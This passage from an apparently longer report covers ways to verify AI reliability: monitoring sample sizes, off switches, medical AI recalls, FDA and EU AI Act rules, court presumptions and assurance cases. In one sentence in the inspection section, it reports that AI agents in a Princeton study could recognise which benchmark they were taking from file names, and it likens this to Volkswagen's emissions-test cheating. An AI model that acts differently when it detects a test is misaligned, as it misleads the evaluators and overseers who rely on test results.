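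It takes roughly 250 checked cases to have a four in five chance of noticing that a program's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%. With an alarm at 33 errors in 250 cases, the program would set it off about 81% of the time after that fall, and about 6% of the time if it were still 90% accurate. With only 100 cases and an alarm at 16 errors, the chance of noticing the fall is 43%.

For an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the approximate formula is:

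n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. For 0.90 and 0.85, the formula gives 252 cases. This assumes the hospital knows the old accuracy exactly. If the 90% came from a test no larger than the new sample, the test and the new sample would each need about 540 cases.

Checking 250 cases at ten a week takes 25 weeks. If the hospital sees 500 patients a week, the program will make 25 extra errors a week, or 625 before the sample is complete. At 50 checks a week, the sample takes five weeks and the program will make 125 extra errors.

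The formula also helps explain why Anthropic's first fault was hard to notice. Even if every misdirected request had failed, an accuracy of 90% would have dropped only to 89.3%, and about 11,000 checked answers would be needed for the same chance of detecting the drop. A fault that affects few requests is easier to find by testing each group of servers separately.

### Alarms and the off switch

If the hospital checks 250 new cases every month with the alarm at 33 errors, it has about an even chance of at least one false alarm within a year. It could respond to a first alarm by immediately checking another 250 cases. Alternatively, it could keep a running total, adding 7 points for each wrong answer and subtracting 1 for each right one, but never going below zero. At 90% accuracy the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per case, and at 85% it tends to rise by 0.2. A large sudden fall in accuracy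 sets off this alarm much sooner than a small one, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for a full batch. The hospital can use simulation to choose the total that sets off the alarm.

Some events should set off an alarm without any statistical analysis, such as a single missed case of a condition the program must never miss, or a blood test that has disappeared from the data. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends setting stopping or rollback rules in advance, staging releases, and keeping a record of each version. With a staged release, a bad update reaches one ward before it reaches the whole hospital.

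The rules also have to name a person who can switch the system off. A senior doctor on duty should be able to do so at night, without a committee meeting or the supplier's consent, and someone else should have to approve turning it back on. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had made them unreliable. By contrast, the Dutch probation service took months to suspend OXREC.

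It is often better to switch a system off before anyone has proved what is wrong. Anthropic reversed one change for Claude Sonnet 4 even though its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault in that model. The reversal was easy because an earlier version was available, so a hospital should also keep an earlier version of its system ready.

### When a useful alert looks false

Checking predictions against outcomes is harder when people act on the predictions. Suppose a program warns nurses which patients on a ward will need intensive care. In a silent trial with 1,000 patients, it flags 100, of whom 40 go on to need intensive care, and misses another 10. The hospital then shows the alerts to staff, whose early treatment prevents half of the emergencies the program flags.

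| | Alerts hidden | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who need intensive care | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who need it | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The program is as good as it was before, and 20 patients are better off. But the alerts for those 20 patients count as false alarms in the records, so the program's positive predictive value and sensitivity both look worse. If early treatment always worked, both would be zero.

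Retraining the program on the new records would make it worse, because it would learn that the 20 patients had never been in danger. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with intensive-care records from New York and Boston, and found that retraining a model on outcomes changed by its own predictions made it less accurate. The error can also go the other way, because a sepsis alert can prompt the treatment that counts as evidence of sepsis.

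No remedy is perfect. The hospital can hide the alerts for a small random group of patients, which gives a fair comparison but is hard to defend once staff believe the alerts save lives. It can introduce the program one ward at a time and compare wards. A doctor can read the records of flagged patients and judge whether they were getting worse when the alert came, though this is partly subjective. The simplest check is to count all patients who need intensive care. In the example, this number falls from 50 to 30 per 1,000, which is what the hospital wanted from the program.

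### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasts can be checked against the storm's actual path because an evacuation doesn't change that path. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for up to five days ahead, so the first results arrive within hours. After the season, the center compares every forecast with the storm's final reconstructed track and measures the error as the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

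*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) also compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the storm's current motion. A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecasts missed by an average of 53 nautical miles and had a skill of 72%, which implies the baseline missed by about 190.

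The baseline shows whether forecasts have got worse or storms have got harder to predict. In 2025, official forecast errors for Atlantic wind strength were 40% to 50% above the five-year average at the longer ranges, but the baseline's errors had risen by up to 90%, and the center's skill was still close to its best ever. A hospital could do the same by running a simple formula, based on age and a few vital signs, alongside its sepsis model. If both get worse, the patients have probably become harder to assess.

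Google DeepMind's AI model has done well under this system. In 2025 its track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones in the Atlantic up to three days ahead, and better in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues compared forecasts only for times when every model had produced one, so the first storms of the season are excluded because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

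Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives the model's record up to 6 September 2026, using data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The model predicted tracks better than every other publicly available model and beat the official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, but it only matched them on wind strength. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and anyone with the published tracks can test such a claim.

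Users need more than a low average error. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts swung back and forth between runs. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding on an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't reverse every six hours, so the center measures consistency as well as error.

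Regular checking also exposes bad models quickly. In 2025, the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but was worse than the simple baseline at predicting wind strength. By August 2026, its developers had released a correction that cut this error on the 2025 storms to a third of its previous size, though the correction has yet to be shown to work on new storms.

### Recalls of medical AI

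Medical AI has no equivalent public record of predictions and outcomes. Recalls are the main public evidence of what goes wrong after release. (A recall can mean a correction, such as a software fix, and doesn't always remove the product.)

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, and delays or loss of function for 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market. The faults behind these early recalls were probably there from the start, and better testing might have caught some of them.

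Chen and colleagues took the root causes that manufacturers gave and compared them with those for other devices on the same route, 510(k). This route usually requires a device to be similar to one already on sale.

| Root cause | AI devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Changes to software | 4% | 0.7% |

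AI devices depend on software, so much of this difference is unsurprising. Among software-related devices in general, software design caused 32% of recalls. Many faults are also unrelated to learned predictions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* mentions, for example, scans that were lost or went to multiple patients.

Devices without evidence from patients seem to be recalled more often. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern after allowing for company type, year and medical specialty. Neither study shows that the missing evidence caused the faults, but buyers have good reason to ask for that evidence.

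A lack of recalls or complaints is weak evidence of reliability. In Ren and colleagues' study, 826 of the 903 devices had no matching report in either safety database, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. A gradual decline in performance is even less likely to be reported. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that such a decline isn't a reportable event under the rules of the FDA, the US regulator, so the agency's database of adverse events can't capture it.

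Published results on patient outcomes are rarer still. A 2026 article by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Manufacturers may have unpublished monitoring data, but hospitals can't use it when choosing a product.

### The FDA's approach to monitoring and updates

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering AI devices throughout their lifetime. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers should generally "have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes. Such guidance isn't binding, and the FDA has been slow to finish this draft. The agency left it off its A-list of final guidance topics for fiscal year 2026. In April 2026 the head of the FDA's device centre still planned to issue a final version,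 according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA has since published a discussion paper, in August 2026, asking for views on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them. In October it named AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Manufacturers generally lock a medical device's AI model once the FDA has authorised it, so the model doesn't keep learning from new patients. If its accuracy falls, the manufacturer may want to retrain it, but a significant change normally requires a new application. The manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. The FDA approves the plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets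 out what the agency wants a plan to include. An approved plan doesn't permit new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or learning without supervision.

The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, used such a plan to retrain it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. The maker also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for any of the subgroups tested. These requirements prevent a manufacturer from lowering the standard to suit the update, but how much the tests show depends on which patients they include.

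Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7%) of 168 devices authorised in 2024, but it counted a different set of devices.

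Even an approved plan may leave hospitals poorly informed about updates. Only 74% of the 43 plans described how the manufacturer would notify users, most often through new labelling or instructions, which busy staff may not read. A hospital's contract should therefore require written notice of every update and enough time for the hospital to run its fixed set of images through the new version before it is used on patients.

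## Showing regulators, auditors and courts that a system is reliable

Regulators, auditors and judges usually get involved after the testing is over. They did not watch the hospital run its silent trial or choose its threshold, and they may have only a few days to decide whether to believe the results.

### What an inspection can establish

The European expert group wanted reliability partly because it makes scrutiny possible. An inspector might test the wrist program on 300 images and find that it is right about 270. That result applies to the 50,000 images the clinics will take next year only if the program handles them in much the same way.

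But inspectors can examine an unreliable system too, and finding out that it is unreliable is useful. Michigan's review of its fraud findings and the Dutch inspectors who read OXREC's code both found unreliable systems this way. A program that is wrong at random 40% of the time is also easy to measure, because 1,000 test cases will give its error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

Inspection requires stable behaviour, but a stable system can still be a bad one. The findings do not apply to everyday use if something that affects the system has changed or was different during the inspection. For example, the supplier may update the model a week later, or the inspector's images may all come from new scanners when everyday use includes older ones.

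Systems sometimes behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the standard emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test was running. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the problem by measuring cars on ordinary roads, and repeating the official test would never have revealed it. Some of the AI agents in Princeton's study could similarly use file names to identify which benchmark they were taking.

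If a system's outputs aren't reproducible, an auditor reviewing a single decision needs a log of the original run. Suppose an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts. The auditor can estimate that the agent refuses about 40% of such requests, but running the request again won't explain why it refused a particular customer, because the next run may approve it.

### Whether the system works at all

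In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst argue that the question of whether an AI system works comes before whether it is fair, private or explainable, which is where public debate often starts. They sort reported failures into four groups: impossible tasks, such as recognising criminals by their faces; engineering mistakes; faults that appear only after release; and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

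If policymakers assume that a product works, they may write rules that a useless product can satisfy. For example, a program that assigned risk scores at random would satisfy a rule requiring equal error rates across ethnic groups. The long dispute over COMPAS was mostly about how its errors were distributed rather than how many it made. Raji and colleagues want regulators to make more use of consumer-protection and product-liability law, which already applies to products that don't do what the seller promised.

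It makes sense to demand evidence that an AI system is reliable even if the typical product is good. AI has become far more capable since 2022, and it would be unreasonable today to presume that a chatbot or a mammography program is useless. But a buyer in Ontario could have chosen an AI scribe from any of 20 approved vendors, nine of whose products had invented content in the tests.

The argument is weaker if it means that functionality must always come first. Someone who thinks police should not use face recognition at a demonstration has no reason to wait for accuracy figures before objecting.

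### An assurance case for the wrist program

In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers present their evidence in an **assurance case**, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three parts: claims about the system or its surroundings; evidence from observations, measurements or experiments; and an argument that connects the two. The argument supports each broad claim with narrower ones, and the narrowest claims with evidence.

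The supplier might claim that the wrist program will be right about at least 85% of images at each of the nine modern clinics, in every month for two years. Part of the case could look like this.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program was accurate enough at every clinic | In a silent trial, it was right about 88% of 600 images at the worst clinic | The margin of error is nearly 3 points, so the true figure could be close to 85% |
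| The trial patients resemble future patients | The trial included every wrist X-ray from January to March | Children break more wrists in summer |
| Somebody will notice if accuracy falls | A radiologist checks 250 random cases a month | That is about 28 per clinic, too few to notice a fall at one of them |
| Nobody will use the program with the old scanner | The program rejects images from that model | A clinic may buy another scanner that nobody has tested |

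The doubts column is the most useful one for an outsider. The supplier can remove some doubts by narrowing the claim to adults or by gathering more evidence, for instance by continuing the trial until August. If it leaves a doubt open, the hospital at least knows what risk it is accepting. Bloomfield and Rushby believe a strong case should be indefeasible, which roughly means no new information would overturn it. They also believe somebody should argue against the case.

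Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why the argument is useful even when the supplier has already run tests. With no other evidence, a program that gets through a long test without a failure has only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. But if careful engineering has already made people 95% confident that the program has no dangerous faults, a result they cite lets people expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have seen. If a new aircraft system must be safe for 100,000 hours in its first year of service, 10,000 hours of testing would then be enough, which is a little over a year on one machine. Experience from the first year of service then supports the claim for the second year.

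A learned system may not qualify for this shortcut, because the 95% confidence has to come from understanding how the software works, and nobody understands a neural network with millions of weights that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore prefer to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler conventional programs, which they call guards. A guard for the wrist program could read the scanner's model and the patient's age from the image file and block everything outside an approved list. This would remove the doubt about new scanners, but no simple program can check whether the bone is broken. Driverless cars present the same difficulty, because a guard often needs AI to detect other vehicles.

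An assurance case can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type of aircraft that had flown for some 30 years was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore ask who looked for reasons to doubt an assurance case, and whether that person had anything to lose by finding one.

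### What an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to check the claim about the wrist program needs at least five things from the supplier:

- **The intended use**, including the patients, equipment, staff and period. Without it, nobody can choose suitable test cases, and the supplier can dismiss any failure as misuse.
- **The test data**, or at least where and when it comes from, who decided the right answers, and which cases the testers left out. Much of the dispute about Epic's first sepsis model concerned how the company had defined sepsis.
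- **The number of errors in each group**, with the number of cases. An accuracy of 60% means little if it comes from ten children.
- **The change history**, with every version, its date and its known faults. A court may need to know which version was running on a particular day four years ago.
- **Access to run independent tests** on cases that the supplier has never seen. If the supplier gets hold of the inspector's images, it can train the next version on them.

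For a learned system, this access is usually more useful than the source code. If testers suspect that the wrist program relies on the letter in the corner of the film, they can cover the letter and see whether the answers change. The source code was more useful for OXREC, because its formula was public and the mistake was in the code.

The list resembles one that Lord Arbuthnot and others proposed for British courts in 2024. Under their proposal, a court judging whether a computer system was reliable could have considered its security, the steps its operator took to find and fix errors, any independent audits, and assessments by regulators (Post Office Scandal, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*).

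### Trade secrets

Suppliers often refuse to share some of this information because they consider it a trade secret. Eric Loomis could not see how COMPAS had calculated the score that the court considered at his sentencing. In Houston, Texas, the school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company that made EVAAS kept the method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial with their claim that this violated their right to due process. The district then settled, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

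When outsiders get access to a system, they sometimes find things that the owner had not disclosed. New York City's crime laboratory had its own program, FST, for analysing mixtures of several people's DNA. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the source code to a defence expert, who found that the program dropped some of the data from its calculations in ways users might not know about. The laboratory said this did not affect the soundness of its method.

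Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their work from competitors, and the Houston teachers had no need to publish the formula. A judge can let an expert examine a program under a confidentiality order, which protects the company and still allows the check. Secrecy also disadvantages the owner, because if nobody outside the company has tested a program, the only evidence of its good results is the company's word. NIST accepts that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, but points out that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

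### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems. These include programs that help decide who gets public benefits or estimate whether someone will reoffend, and AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

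Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups or fail-safe plans for this. If the system continues to learn after release, the supplier must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The system must also resist attacks, such as attempts to corrupt its training data.

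Article 15 requires consistent performance over the lifecycle. This is close to the engineering definition of reliability because it includes time, although the article does not mention reliability by name. It sets no figures, so a supplier and a regulator can disagree about whether missing 30% of fractures is "appropriate". The answer depends on what the clinic would do without the program.

Other articles of the Act give regulators much of the evidence an outsider needs. Suppliers must keep technical documentation, and the authorities can demand the training and test data. They can also see the source code if they need it and other tests have not been enough. But for most of the uses the Act lists, including decisions about benefits and predictions of reoffending, suppliers assess their own compliance before selling, so an outsider may not see the evidence until something has gone wrong.

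None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Suppliers had until 2 August 2026 to comply with most of them, but in June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a program that assesses benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as the wrist program. The change is now in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

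Orrick explains that a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its supplier substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the Dutch probation service brought back OXREC without substantial changes, and the tool counted as high-risk AI, the service might therefore have until 2030. A private company's unmodified program might never have to comply.

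### The missing standards for accuracy and robustness

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards are late. These standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements that a supplier can test. They are voluntary, but a supplier that follows an approved one is presumed to conform to the law. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law.

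The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, describes a plan to cover accuracy, robustness, logging, transparency and human oversight in a single AI trustworthiness framework. The framework is now a series of drafts numbered prEN 18229, and its contents have been rearranged.

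| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency (formerly accuracy and robustness) | German draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The catalogue of DIN, Germany's standards body, still gives the title of Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary underneath describes a standard on transparency. The July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, gives Part 2 the title "Transparency" and has no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both as new projects. The standards bodies seem to have moved the two subjects out of Part 2 and given each its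 own part.

This leaves little time. DIN gives September 2025 as the start of the project for Part 2, about 16 months before its draft. If Parts 4 and 5 take equally long, their drafts will appear in December 2027, when the first duties begin. Text left over from the old Part 2 may speed up the drafting, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the work sooner. But once a standard is published, the Commission still has to review it before it has any legal effect.

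Even the finished standards may not tell a hospital how accurate a fracture program must be. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy, but it is not specific to any sector. It will probably set out how to choose, measure and report accuracy, and leave the required level to the supplier. A related standard, EN 18286, is ready and covers the quality management systems that suppliers need under the Act. An inspector can use it to check whether a company has a testing procedure, but even a good procedure doesn't guarantee that the system is reliable.

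The United States has no equivalent federal law. NIST's framework, which is under revision, is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without penalty.

### A proposed US rule on machine evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and be based on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. But a party might offer a program's output without an expert, for example through an employee who only ran the program. The other side then has nobody to question about how the program works.

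Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring machine-generated evidence to meet the same conditions when no expert presents it. Law360 gives the example of a program used to assess whether two works in a copyright dispute are substantially similar. The rule would exempt the output of "basic scientific instruments", presumably things like thermometers and scales.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts need the new rule. According to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the US Justice Department believes that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also calls the new rule redundant. Other critics fear that it would encourage parties to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status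 quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is convincing, since adding conditions to such evidence can hardly make it easier to use. Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", so that the rule would cover a program's opinion on a copyright dispute but not an ordinary phone record.

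Proposed Rule 707 has stalled, so federal courts must still rely on the existing rules. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on the proposal and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026), the committee recommended no action for now. It revised the text and planned to study it further, along with the problem of deepfakes. A symposium on whether the rule is needed at all is scheduled for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

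It would not have helped most of the people described earlier even if it had been. The federal evidence rules generally don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence, and they don't bind state courts. Police could therefore still use a false face match to get a warrant, and judges could still consider a secret risk score.

### The British presumption and the Post Office

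Under a common-law presumption, courts in England and Wales assume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A defendant who disagrees has to find some evidence of a fault before the prosecution needs to prove that the computer was working correctly.

The law on computer evidence used to be stricter. Section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone relying on such evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

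In the same year, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, and that it had argued for the change in the law. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and had done so many times. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

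Computers are right most of the time, but that is weak support for the presumption because courts don't see a random sample of what computers do. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting system, and in one year it creates a large false shortfall at 20 of them. The accounts are free of such errors at 99.8% of branches. If somebody steals at another 20 branches, 40 will show a large shortfall, and in half of those cases nobody has stolen anything. The same effect makes most sepsis alerts wrong. A court needs to know what share of suspicious results are real, and that share can be very low even when the system is rarely wrong.

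It is less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. The writer behind the Post Office Scandal site, who has long reported on the affair, knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. According to DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption can protect against a party that misleads the court. In the subpostmasters' lawsuit, for example, the Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon.

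The government is right that disclosure mattered more than the presumption. A subpostmaster could have used the error log to rebut the presumption, and would have struggled without the log under any rule. But a presumption can have an effect even when nobody cites it, because it determines what a prosecutor has to prepare. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon was working, someone would have had to ask Fujitsu about faults before each trial.

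Restoring the old section 69 might not achieve this, since the proof it required could be a formality. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the country's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working properly. A better rule would require the prosecution to hand over the error log and change history, and would give the defence the means to have an expert read them. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords how people could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it.

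As of December 2026, the presumption still stands. The government asked for evidence on it in January 2025. In February and March 2026, members of the Lords proposed amendments to remove it, then withdrew them. Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, wanted to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead of a new Act. According to Parallel Parliament, he also described a letter in which she compared the law in other countries. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must first meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot pointed out that trials still go ahead in both countries.

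Work on the rules has so far been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) includes an item on computer evidence, but it concerns hearsay and compliance with existing conditions. The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence.

### Whether reliability is enough for trust

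The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that showing beyond reasonable doubt that a system is reliable can be enough to justify using it in medicine, even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they were right to, because it did work. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek similarly argue that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's result they can't trace, if it comes from a process that has proved reliable.

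Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The explanation was convincing, but in a randomised trial patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. For the same reason, the Swedish screening trial is a better reason to use a mammography program than any account of how its network recognises a tumour.

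The comparison with aspirin is weak because aspirin is the same molecule in every packet, while a supplier can replace a model overnight and keep its name. A track record applies only to one version in one kind of use. When either changes, people who relied on the record without understanding the system have little evidence that it is still reliable, and even the Nimrod's long record did not prevent the crash that killed its crew.

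Another objection is that a system can reliably pursue the wrong aim. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was to use costs as a measure of need.

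A defender of track records can correctly answer that the program was unreliable at its real purpose, finding the patients who needed care. This is why a requirement should describe the outcome that people want. But someone has to notice that the stated aim differs from the real one, and a record of success at the stated aim gives them no reason to check.

Other critics think reliability is the wrong basis for trust. Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a bridge, but can't properly trust it, because it can't be responsible for what it does. On this view, trust belongs with the people and companies behind the system. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means, but it also matters in practice. NIST calls reliability necessary for trustworthiness, but also says in its framework that trustworthy AI depends on accountability.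 When a system with a 99% success rate fails someone, that person needs somebody who must explain the decision, correct it and pay for the damage.

A system needs more accountability when its users can do less about its errors. Forecasters can use Google DeepMind's hurricane model without knowing how it works, because they see within days whether each forecast was right and can switch to another model. A subpostmaster accused of theft has only one case, and needs the records of that case and someone obliged to answer for them.
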